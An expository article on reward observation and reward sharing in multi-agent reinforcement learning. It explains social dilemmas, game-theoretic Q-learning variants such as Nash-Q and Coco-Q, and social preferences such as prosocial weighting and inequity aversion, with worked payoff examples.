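# Public Rewards and Reward Sharing in Multi-Agent Learning

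## Rewards, social dilemmas and what it means to see another agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, usually with a separate reward for each. When each agent maximises its own reward, all of them can end up with less than if they had cooperated. One family of remedies lets agents observe one another's rewards or transfers reward between them, an approach that goes back to the game-theoretic learners of the 1990s.

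### Agents, rewards and Markov games

At each time step, an agent receives an observation (the part of the environment it can see) and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a single number. In an apple-collecting game, the reward might be 1 on steps when the agent eats an apple and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, written π(a | o), the probability that it takes action a after observation o. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise its return, the sum of its rewards over an episode (one play of the game, from start to reset). Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more.

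The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. Game theorists know it as the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the two names denote the same mathematical object, and that the decision process of ordinary reinforcement learning is its one-agent case. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each agent. Agent i looks for the policy that maximises its own expected discounted return:

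$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t^1, \ldots, a_t^N)\right]$$

Agent i's reward is a function of everyone's actions, so the other agents can help or hurt agent i, but their rewards are not inputs to that function. In this model, agent i does not observe what agent j earned, and observing it would not change agent i's objective.

An independent learner learns from its own observations, actions and reward, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. But those agents are also learning. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the transitions that one agent experiences depend on the policies of the others, so its environment keeps changing even when the rules of the game stay the same.

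### Why an independent learner defects

The simplest game in which this goes wrong is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story behind the name, which DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* retells, the police offer each of two suspects freedom in return for testimony against the other. Staying silent is cooperation and testifying is defection. With rewards in place of prison terms, the game looks like this (the row agent's reward comes first):

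| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other agent defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two selfish agents both defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

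A learning algorithm reaches the same outcome without any such reasoning. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, while defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting earns 1 + q more, which is positive for any q. An algorithm that shifts the policy towards higher expected reward will therefore lower the agent's probability of cooperating at every update. The other agent's algorithm does the same. Each agent loses reward as its partner defects more often, but its own update can only change its own behaviour, and defecting still earns it more than cooperating. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs and no payments between the agents, each exact gradient step reduces the probability of cooperation by a fixed amount.

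This argument assumes that agents remember nothing between rounds. An agent that can see what its partner did last time can retaliate, and defection may no longer be the best policy against a partner that retaliates.

The best choice also changes if an agent maximises the sum of the two rewards. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields a total of 6 and defecting yields 5. If the other agent defects, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2, so cooperation is better in both cases. But to learn from the sum, the agent needs access to the other agent's reward.

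### Sequential social dilemmas

Cooperation is a single action in a matrix game, but most real cases are less clear-cut. Fishing sustainably, for example, involves many actions over a long period, and a fleet can do it to a greater or lesser degree. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed defining cooperation as a property of policies.

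They start from a two-player Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Playing the policies against each other gives four long-run payoffs: R when both cooperate, P when both defect, S for a cooperator facing a defector, and T for a defector facing a cooperator. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some states, these payoffs satisfy four conditions:

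1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The matrix above has R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5, and meets all four conditions. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) measures greed, the temptation to exploit a cooperator, as T − R, and fear, the wish to avoid being exploited, as P − S. Here greed is 2 and fear is 1. The learner's advantage from defecting, 1 + q, is the average of the two, with greed weighted by the probability that the other agent cooperates and fear by the probability that it defects. In Chicken, players defect only out of greed, and in Stag Hunt only out of fear.

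The choice of which policies count as cooperative is partly arbitrary. In Gathering, one of Leibo and colleagues' games, two agents compete for apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often an agent fired. Policies with firing rates below a lower threshold count as cooperative, those above a higher threshold count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

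A two-by-two table does not stretch to larger groups. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead compare what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators varies. Write C(k) and D(k) for those two payoffs when k of the other N − 1 players cooperate. Their conditions then amount to the following:

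1. C(N − 1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
2. C(N − 1) > C(0): everyone cooperating beats cooperating alone.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), or when k is large (greed), or both.

With two players, these reduce to the earlier list without its condition on taking turns. Hughes and colleagues also single out intertemporal dilemmas, where defecting is the best choice in the short run but harms the group later.

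### Three test games

Three small games recur in this literature. They ask for different things: volunteering, unpaid work and restraint.

Escape Room comes from Yang and colleagues (2020). Each of N agents can stay put, go to a lever or go to a door. The door opens only on a step when at least M agents pull the lever, and each agent at the door then receives a reward of 10. Each agent pulling the lever receives −1. An episode lasts at most five steps. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) sets M to half the group, rounded up. With five agents, three must pull the lever, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. The 2020 version also gave agents −1 for going to the door while too few were at the lever, so selfish learners ended with negative totals, whereas under the 2026 rules they end with zero.

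Escape Room fits the formal definition a little awkwardly. Always pulling the lever fails the first condition, because if every agent does it, nobody is at the door and everyone loses 1, which is worse than the 0 they get when nobody pulls. The game becomes a dilemma once cooperating means taking turns over many episodes. Five agents who take turns pulling the lever average 3.4 each per episode, and any one of them could earn more by skipping its turns while the others pulled in its place.

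Cleanup, from Hughes and colleagues, is a public goods game. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in a field. Waste builds up in a river away from the field, and apples grow more slowly as it accumulates. In the original version, growth stops once waste covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins past that point, so no one can eat until someone has cleaned. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so an agent collects more reward by staying in the field as long as others clean.

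Commons Harvest comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Eating an apple gives a reward of 1 here too, but apples regrow only near other apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty cell produces an apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples lie within two cells of it, 0.02 for two apples, 0.005 for one and 0 for none. An apple therefore takes 20 steps on average to return with three neighbours and 200 with one. Once a patch has no apples left, it stays bare until the episode ends. The agent that eats the last apple gets the full reward for it, while all the agents share the loss of future apples.

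In experiments by Perolat and colleagues, independent deep Q-network agents fell into this trap. For roughly the first 900 episodes, they harvested too poorly to deplete the apples much. As they improved, they stripped the map until they were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. A single agent on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably. Groups also recovered later in training, but mostly by removing competitors rather than through restraint. Agents could hit one another with a beam that removed the target for 25 steps, and more frequent hits left fewer agents harvesting at any one time.

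Independent learners still fail in the other two games when trained with a more recent algorithm. Mohamed and colleagues used the popular proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm, and their agents never learned to pull the lever in Escape Room and rarely cleaned in Cleanup.

The rules vary enough between papers that their raw scores cannot be compared. A Cleanup episode lasts 50 steps in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 1,000 in Mohamed and colleagues'. Hughes and colleagues replaced the removal beam with a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it and 50 from its target's. Yang and colleagues disabled punishment in Cleanup.

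### Four kinds of access

"Seeing another agent's reward" can mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart. Take one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agent A cooperates and agent B defects. What A can know or do depends on its access:

- With its own reward only, A learns that it received 0. This is the position of an independent learner.
- With others' observations and actions, A also learns that B defected, and what B saw when it made the choice.
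- If A can read others' rewards, it learns that B received 5. B's reward is then a public reward, one that agents other than its recipient can read.
- If A can change others' rewards, it can add to B's 5 or take something away, and B will learn from the altered number.

Anyone who has the payoff matrix can work out B's reward from B's action, but a learner starts without the matrix. Even an agent that sees an event clearly may not know how much reward it gave another agent. In one experiment, Mohamed and colleagues gave two of five Cleanup agents a reward of 2 for an apple and the others 1. Every agent could watch its neighbours eat, but could not tell from watching how much reward they received.

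An agent can sometimes change another agent's reward without being able to see it. Yang and colleagues give each agent an incentive function, which learns how much reward to send to every other agent. Its inputs are the giver's own observation and the others' actions, not their rewards. But the giver must also work out how the rewards it sends will change the recipients' behaviour, and in the fully decentralised version of the method, it uses their observations and rewards to simulate how they learn.

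### Access during training and access while acting

A policy turns observations into actions, normally without taking rewards as input. The training algorithm then uses the reward to make the action more or less likely. An agent can therefore depend on other agents' rewards throughout training but not afterwards.

Most methods that use other agents' rewards use them only during training. For an agent with inequity aversion, for instance, the algorithm computes a penalty for earning less or more than the others, combines it with the agent's own reward, and trains the policy on the result. Mohamed and colleagues' true-reward learners, whose social preferences are computed from the other agents' actual rewards, also have policies that act on their own observations alone. The comparison learners don't receive those rewards, but they still receive all agents' observations and actions during training.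 Giving agents more information while learning than while acting is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

The agents in Hughes and colleagues' work also observe a smoothed running total of every player's reward at each time step, so others' rewards are an input to the policy itself. Yang and colleagues kept this input when they rebuilt these inequity-averse agents for comparison. Withdrawing the rewards after training would remove part of the policy's input.

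In either form, these methods rely on real-time reward access, meaning the agent receives the other agents' rewards at every time step. If learning continues after deployment, the agent still needs these rewards, even if its policy never takes them as input.

### Measuring how well a group does

The return is an adequate score for a single agent, but a group needs several scores, because the total return can be high even when one agent did all the work and received no reward.

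Collective return is the sum of all agents' returns. Perolat and colleagues call it efficiency and divide it by the length of the episode, which makes no difference to comparisons within a game of fixed length. Equality, in their definition and that of Hughes and colleagues, is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

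Here R_i is agent i's return. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one agent earns everything. The formula stops making sense if fines push the total return to zero or below. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In Commons Harvest, a low value means agents ate early and left little for later.

Mohamed and colleagues add two measures that react to the worst-off agent. The lowest agent return is what its name suggests. Nash welfare is a geometric mean of the returns, which they compute as

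$$NW = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\left(1 + [R_i + c]_+\right)\right) - 1$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero. The shift c is 0 in Cleanup and Commons Harvest and 5 in Escape Room, where an agent that pulls the lever at every step can finish with −5. Adding 1 inside the logarithm prevents a single zero from overriding all the other values in the score.

Two agents are enough to show how the measures come apart (with c = 0):

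| Returns | Collective return | Equality | Lowest agent return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 100 | 0.6 | 10 | about 31 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | about 9 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Collective return is the same for the first three groups. Equality is at its maximum in the last group, whose agents are all equally poor. Nash welfare is high only when the group produces a lot and every agent gets a fair share of it.

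The score also depends on when returns are averaged. Two agents that alternate between 100 and 0 look very unequal in any single episode. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before applying the formula, so this pair scores 50, the same as two agents that split the reward evenly in every episode. If the same agent always got the 100, the pair would score about 9.

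## 1998 to 2013: learners that observe every player's payoff

The game-theoretic learners of the 1990s grew out of Q-learning, a standard method for a single agent. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

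$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,], \qquad V(s') = \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the estimated value of that state, and the learning rate α sets how much the table entry changes. For one agent in a fixed environment, the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action and lowers α at a suitable rate.

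An independent learner can use this rule unchanged, and it needs to see only its own reward. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two faults in this approach. The entry for an action ignores what the other agents did, although the reward depends on it. The maximum over the agent's own actions is also a poor estimate of the next state's value when other agents affect what happens there.

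If agents can see one another's actions, the first fault is easy to fix by giving the table an entry for every joint action (a combination of one action per agent). To fix the second, the agent has to predict how the others will act in the next state. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they make this prediction.

In two special kinds of game, an agent can make the prediction without observing anyone else's reward. In a zero-sum game, the two players' rewards add up to zero, so each player can work out the other's reward by changing the sign of its own. Michael Littman's minimax-Q algorithm of 1994 covers this case. It values a state at the most the agent can guarantee itself, whatever the opponent does. In a common-payoff game, all agents get the same reward, so each already knows what the others received. Most games, including the social dilemmas of the previous section, are neither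 zero-sum nor common-payoff. In these general-sum games, an agent cannot infer anyone else's reward from its own.

### Nash Q-learning

In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Wellman (1998) extended Q-learning to general-sum games by predicting that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent and possibly random, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

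A Nash Q-learner keeps a table for itself and another for each of the other agents. After every step, it observes all the actions and all the rewards, and updates the table of each agent j:

$$Q_j(s, a^1, \ldots, a^N) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s, a^1, \ldots, a^N) + \alpha\,[\,r_j + \gamma\, \text{NashQ}_j(s')\,]$$

To find the last term, the agent treats the entries for s′ in all the tables as the payoffs of a one-shot game, called the stage game. It computes a Nash equilibrium of this game, and NashQ_j(s′) is agent j's payoff at that equilibrium.

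The learner uses each other agent j's reward, r_j, to update the table it keeps for j. That table helps determine the equilibrium, and therefore the value the learner assigns to its own next state.

Suppose two Nash Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section repeatedly, with γ = 0.9 and no memory of earlier rounds. The equilibrium is worth 1 per round to each agent, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Each table entry settles at the immediate reward plus 9 (0.9 × 10). Mutual cooperation is then worth 12 to each agent and mutual defection 10, while a lone defector gets 14 and a lone cooperator 9. Adding 9 to every payoff does not change the incentives, so both agents defect. Their tables include the higher values for mutual cooperation, but each agent maximizes its own return and uses the other's rewards only to predict what the other will do.

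*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested Nash Q-learning on two grid games with two players each. Learning always converged in the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three. Agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash Q-learning than with single-agent Q-learning. Even when only one agent used Nash Q-learning, both did better than when both used single-agent Q-learning.

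The game of Chicken shows why having several equilibria is a problem. In the version that Shoham and colleagues use, two agents each choose to yield or dare. They get 2 each if both yield and 0 each if both dare. If only one dares, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. In one equilibrium the first agent dares and the second yields, and in another they swap roles. Even when both agents see all the rewards, they can't work out from them which equilibrium to pick, and if each computes the one that favours itself, both dare and get 0.

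The method also scales badly. With five agents and eight actions each, every table needs 8⁵ = 32,768 entries per state, and each agent keeps five tables.

### Friend-or-Foe and Correlated Q-learning

Nash Q-learning provably converges in two classes of game. In the first, every stage game that arises during learning has a joint action that gives every agent its highest possible payoff. In the second, every stage game has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent is worse off if another deviates.

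Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, gave each class its own, simpler rule. With two agents, the first agent values the next state as follows:

$$\text{Friend: } V_1(s') = \max_{a_1, a_2} Q_1(s', a_1, a_2)$$

$$\text{Foe: } V_1(s') = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1)\, Q_1(s', a_1, a_2)$$

The Friend rule assumes that the other agent will choose whatever is best for the first. The Foe rule is the same as minimax-Q and assumes the worst. Neither formula contains Q₂, so the agent needs to see the other's actions but not its rewards, though it must be told which rule applies. In the games where Nash Q-learning provably converges, an agent that knows the class of game can therefore find the same values without seeing the other agent's rewards.

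Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall's Correlated Q-learning keeps all the tables of Nash Q-learning but replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by ignoring its recommendation. In Chicken, a coin toss could decide who dares. An agent told to yield knows the other will dare, so it gets 1 by yielding and would get 0 by daring. An agent told to dare gets 3 and would get 2 by yielding. Each agent averages 2, compared with 1.5 in the Nash equilibrium where both choose at random. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) notes that a correlated equilibrium is also easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, but the convergence problems are similar.

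None of these rules solves even a stripped-down Escape Room. Suppose two agents each choose once between the lever and the door, and one agent at the lever is enough to open it. Pulling costs 1, and an agent at the open door gets 10:

| | Other pulls the lever | Other goes to the door |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pulls the lever | −1, −1 | −1, 10 |
| Agent goes to the door | 10, −1 | 0, 0 |

(Staying put would always pay 0 and never beat going to the door, so the table omits it.) Going to the door is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore go to the door and get nothing, whichever rule they use:

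| Method | How agent 1 values a state | Rewards it must observe | Value of this game to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Its best own action | Its own | 0 |
| Friend-Q | The joint action that is best for itself | Its own | 10 |
| Foe-Q | The most it can guarantee itself | Its own | 0 |
| Nash Q-learning | Its payoff in a Nash equilibrium | Everyone's | 0 |
| Correlated Q-learning | Its payoff in a correlated equilibrium | Everyone's | 0 |

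Friend-Q's 10 is a mistake, since it relies on the other agent to pull the lever at a loss.

### Coco-Q and side payments

The pair could earn 10 − 1 = 9 in this game, but whoever pulls the lever loses 1 and gets nothing back. *Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) proposed a learner for two-player games in which the agents can transfer reward to each other and make binding agreements. It also assumed transferable utility, meaning a unit of reward is worth as much to the agent that receives it as to the agent that gives it up.

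Coco-Q replaces the equilibrium with the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced. It splits a game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they conflict. If A and B are the two agents' payoff matrices, their coco values are

$$\text{coco}_1 = \max \frac{A+B}{2} + \text{minimax}\, \frac{A-B}{2}, \qquad \text{coco}_2 = \max \frac{A+B}{2} - \text{minimax}\, \frac{A-B}{2}$$

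The first term is the team optimum, half of the most that the two agents can earn together. The second is the value of a zero-sum game in which agent 1 tries to raise half the amount by which its payoff exceeds agent 2's, and agent 2 tries to lower it. This value measures bargaining strength and is transferred from one agent's share to the other's.

In the one-shot Escape Room, the team optimum is (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. In the competitive part, going to the door while the other agent pulls the lever is worth 5.5, the reverse is worth −5.5, and the other two outcomes are worth 0. Both agents go to the door, so the value is 0, as it must be in a symmetric game. Each agent should therefore end up with 4.5 + 0 = 4.5. To achieve this, one agent pulls the lever, and the other goes to the door, gets 10 and gives 5.5 of it to the lever-puller. The agent at the door keeps 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, and the lever-puller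 has −1 + 5.5 = 4.5.

The shares become unequal if one agent has a better alternative. Suppose agent 1 could earn 2 by staying put. The team optimum is still 4.5, but agent 1 can now guarantee a value of 1 in the competitive part, so its share rises to 5.5 and agent 2's falls to 3.5. If agent 2 pulls the lever, agent 1 pays it 4.5 rather than 5.5.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the coco value is 3 for each agent. The two cooperate, and no payment is necessary because they already earn the same. Only the binding agreement keeps them cooperating, since without it either agent could gain by defecting.

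For games with many steps, Coco-Q uses the Nash Q-learning update with coco values in place of equilibrium payoffs. Sodomka and colleagues proved that it converges. Half the sum of the two agents' updates is ordinary Q-learning over joint actions, with the average of their rewards as its reward, and half the difference is minimax-Q, with half the difference between their rewards as its reward. Both of those algorithms converge, so Coco-Q does too. The coco value of a game is also unique, so the agents don't have to choose among equilibria.

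Coco-Q needs both agents' rewards to compute each of its two terms. It also assumes that something outside the algorithm enforces the agreement. The 2013 method covers only two players. Extending the coco value to larger groups is difficult, though *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* addresses the many-player case. Coco-Q calculates payments from the value tables, whereas the agents in Yang and colleagues' later method learn what to pay.

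### Why observed payoffs seemed natural

An agent cannot compute an equilibrium from its own payoffs alone. In the one-shot Escape Room, agent 2 loses 1 for pulling the lever. If it received 1 instead, agent 1's payoff table would stay the same, but agent 2 would pull the lever, agent 1 would go to the door, and the game would be worth 10 to agent 1 instead of 0. Any method that values states by their equilibria therefore needs the other agents' payoffs, either as part of a known model or as rewards observed during play.

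These learners need to observe every player's payoff because they use equilibria. An agent could instead watch how often agent 2 pulls the lever and respond to that. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier had described learners that estimate the other agents' policies from the frequency of their past actions and don't need anyone else's rewards. As Shoham and colleagues point out, the procedure works in principle for any general-sum game, but Claus and Boutilier considered it only for common-payoff games.

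Shoham and colleagues' survey sharply criticized Nash Q-learning and its successors. They called the convergence results awkward because the method was meant for general-sum games but was proven to converge only in games closely resembling the two easy kinds. The proofs also require their conditions to hold for every intermediate set of tables, which they considered extremely unlikely and hard to check in advance. When there are several equilibria, the agents need an outside "oracle" to coordinate their choice, and it is unclear why agents that have one should learn to coordinate at all. Correlated Q-learning explicitly requires a coordinating signal, but the survey found no reason to expect the agents to have the particular signal that the algorithm computes.

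The survey's deeper criticism was that the purpose of this work was unclear: "If (e.g.,) Nash-Q is the answer, what is the question?" If one designer controls all the agents, the agents cannot deviate from their instructions, so an equilibrium has no role. The designer could also easily have them share their rewards. If the designer controls only one agent, that agent needs to do well against whatever opponents it meets, and equilibrium play may not achieve this. In Chicken, for example, the best policy against an opponent that learns to respond to what it sees is to dare every time. The opponent learns to yield, and the daring agent gets 3 per round. The teams in the Trading Agent Competition, a contest between trading programs, also did not have their programs compute Nash equilibria.

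The criticism was still current in 2021, when *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* described most of these update rules as ways to compute an equilibrium rather than as learning that self-interested agents would naturally adopt. On that reading, observing everyone's rewards is unremarkable because payoffs are the input to the calculation, but it is a strong assumption when the agents belong to different owners.

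In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning With Unshared Value Functions*, Hu, Gao and An (2014) objected that an agent's value table is private information it may not want to share, and that sharing is unrealistic in distributed systems such as sensor networks. Instead, their agents keep their tables private and ask one another which joint actions are acceptable. They may settle on a joint action that is not an equilibrium, such as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if it gives every agent at least as much as an equilibrium would. In the one-shot Escape Room, no such improvement is possible without a payment, because the agent at the lever gets −1 and would have gotten 0 if nobody had pulled it.

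## From 2017: agents that value one another's rewards

Nash Q-learners use other agents' rewards to predict what those agents will do, and Coco-Q uses them to calculate payments. From 2017, researchers included others' rewards in the agent's own objective. An agent with such a social preference doesn't need to calculate an equilibrium or make a binding agreement. It runs an ordinary learning algorithm, now usually with neural networks instead of value tables, on a reward that partly depends on the others' rewards.

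### Adding the other agent's reward

The simplest social preference is a weighted sum. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give a prosocial agent i with partner j the utility

$$U_i = (1-\kappa)\,R_i + \kappa\,R_j$$

where R is each agent's reward and κ is the weight on the partner's. At κ = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own.

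They studied the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the difficulty is reaching it. In the version they trained agents on, two agents that hunt the stag together get 2 each. An agent that forages for mushrooms gets 1 whatever its partner does. An agent that hunts alone gets g, which is less than 1 and can be far below zero.

Suppose an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p. A selfish agent does better by hunting only if p is above (1 − g)/(2 − g). If g = −2, that threshold is 3/4. Two agents that both start out less confident than this will forage, see each other forage, and become less confident still. For a prosocial agent, the threshold is

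$$p^* = (1-\kappa)\,\frac{1-g}{2-g}$$

so κ = 0.5 halves it, to 3/8 in this case. Foraging is no longer safe for such an agent, because it leaves a partner who hunts to get hurt alone. Hunting alone also looks less bad, since the partner still gets its mushrooms.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in a general class of two-player Stag Hunts, raising either agent's κ enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. The two agents agree that joint hunting is the best outcome, so an agent more inclined to hunt can lead the other to hunt too. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's reward may therefore still benefit from making it prosocial. In their training runs on the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, although neither arrangement guaranteed success.

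The effect weakened in larger groups. With five agents on a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial still greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort among five players determines the payoff for all, the group coordinated poorly even when every agent was prosocial.

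The results also depended on how easily agents found the good outcome by chance. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent and tends to reach it before its partner is there to help, so the agent learns to stay away from the stag. One prosocial agent made little difference in this game. It helped more in a game about waiting for plants to ripen, where agents acting at random often picked a ripe plant and learned that waiting was worthwhile.

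In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a prosocial agent still values mutual cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 1, but defecting against a cooperator is worth 5(1 − κ) to it and cooperating with a defector is worth 5κ. Once κ exceeds 0.4, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, and two such agents get 3 each. But if the partner is selfish, the prosocial agent gets 0 every round while the partner gets 5. It has no reason to stop under its objective, because the pair's total of 5 exceeds the 2 from mutual defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that partners could exploit a prosocial agent this way, and recommended strategies for social dilemmas that cooperate only if the partner does.

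They also noted that sharing rewards can make learning harder. When an agent has little effect on other agents' rewards, adding those rewards to its own mostly adds noise.

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues took their social preference from behavioural economics. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed that people dislike earning less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. For agent i in a group of N, their utility is

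$$U_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\alpha_i\,[r_j - r_i]_+ + \beta_i\,[r_i - r_j]_+\Big)$$

As in the formula for Nash welfare, the square brackets replace negative values with zero. The α term penalises disadvantageous inequity (the agent is behind) and the β term penalises advantageous inequity (the agent is ahead). Hughes and colleagues describe these terms as crude models of envy and guilt.

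The two terms do very different things in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table compares them with a prosocial agent, giving each social weight the value 0.5:

| Agent's preference | Partner cooperates: value of cooperating / defecting | Partner defects: value of cooperating / defecting | Equilibria if both agents have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Mutual defection |
| Prosocial, κ = 0.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 2.5 / 1 | Mutual cooperation |
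| Advantageous, β = 0.5 | 3 / 2.5 | 0 / 1 | Both |
| Disadvantageous, α = 0.5 | 3 / 5 | −2.5 / 1 | Mutual defection |

An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0, so the advantageous term reduces the value of defecting to 5 − 5β. Once β reaches 0.4, this is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation, which then becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because two defectors earn 1 each, with no inequity to penalise, and an agent that switched to cooperating would get 0.

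With β = 0.5, the advantageous term in effect turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. An agent should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. Adding a disadvantageous weight of 0.5 raises this threshold to 7/8, because cooperating with a defector now gives the agent lower utility. On its own, the disadvantageous term makes cooperation less attractive than it is for a selfish agent. It can promote cooperation only if the agents have some way to punish.

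### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares payoffs from a single round. In a game with many steps, two agents may eat the same number of apples but never on the same step. Comparing their rewards at each step would show one ahead, then the other, although they do equally well overall.

Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time. Each agent j has a reward trace, updated at every step:

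$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that, with γ, determines how fast old rewards fade. The algorithm trains agent i on its own reward for the step, minus the two penalties computed from the traces:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\alpha_i\,[e_j^t - e_i^t]_+ + \beta_i\,[e_i^t - e_j^t]_+\Big)$$

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used a decay of γλ = 0.975 for the same kind of trace. With that decay, if one agent eats an apple and another eats one five steps later, their traces at that point are about 0.88 and 1, so they are almost the same in the formula.

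The trace also explains why the weights differ so much from those in the matrix game. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, although the Prisoner's Dilemma needed a β of at least 0.4. An apple stays in the trace for many steps, and the agent is penalized for it on each one. At a decay of 0.975, the apple's contributions to the trace add up to 40 times its value. An agent that stayed ahead of everyone throughout would incur 0.05 × 40 = 2 in penalties, before discounting, for an apple worth 1.

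Each agent's training reward depends on every other agent's trace, and therefore on every other agent's reward at every step. The policy also takes the traces as input, which Hughes and colleagues state in a single sentence: "we allow agents to observe the smoothed reward of every player on each timestep". Mohamed and colleagues, who re-ran inequity aversion in 2026, point out that the social terms require the other agents' rewards, whatever the reason for adopting those terms.

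### Results in Cleanup and Commons Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on both games and compared them with selfish agents that used the same algorithm. The selfish agents failed in both games.

In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents had the advantageous term earned a much higher collective return than selfish agents, and two of the five came to do most of the cleaning. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this makes apples grow for the others to eat. The disadvantageous term did not help. Although agents could fine those who never cleaned, a fine doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

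The advantageous term only works if most of the group has it. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method and call the agents "quite exploitable". A selfish agent in such a group can stay in the apple field while the others clean.

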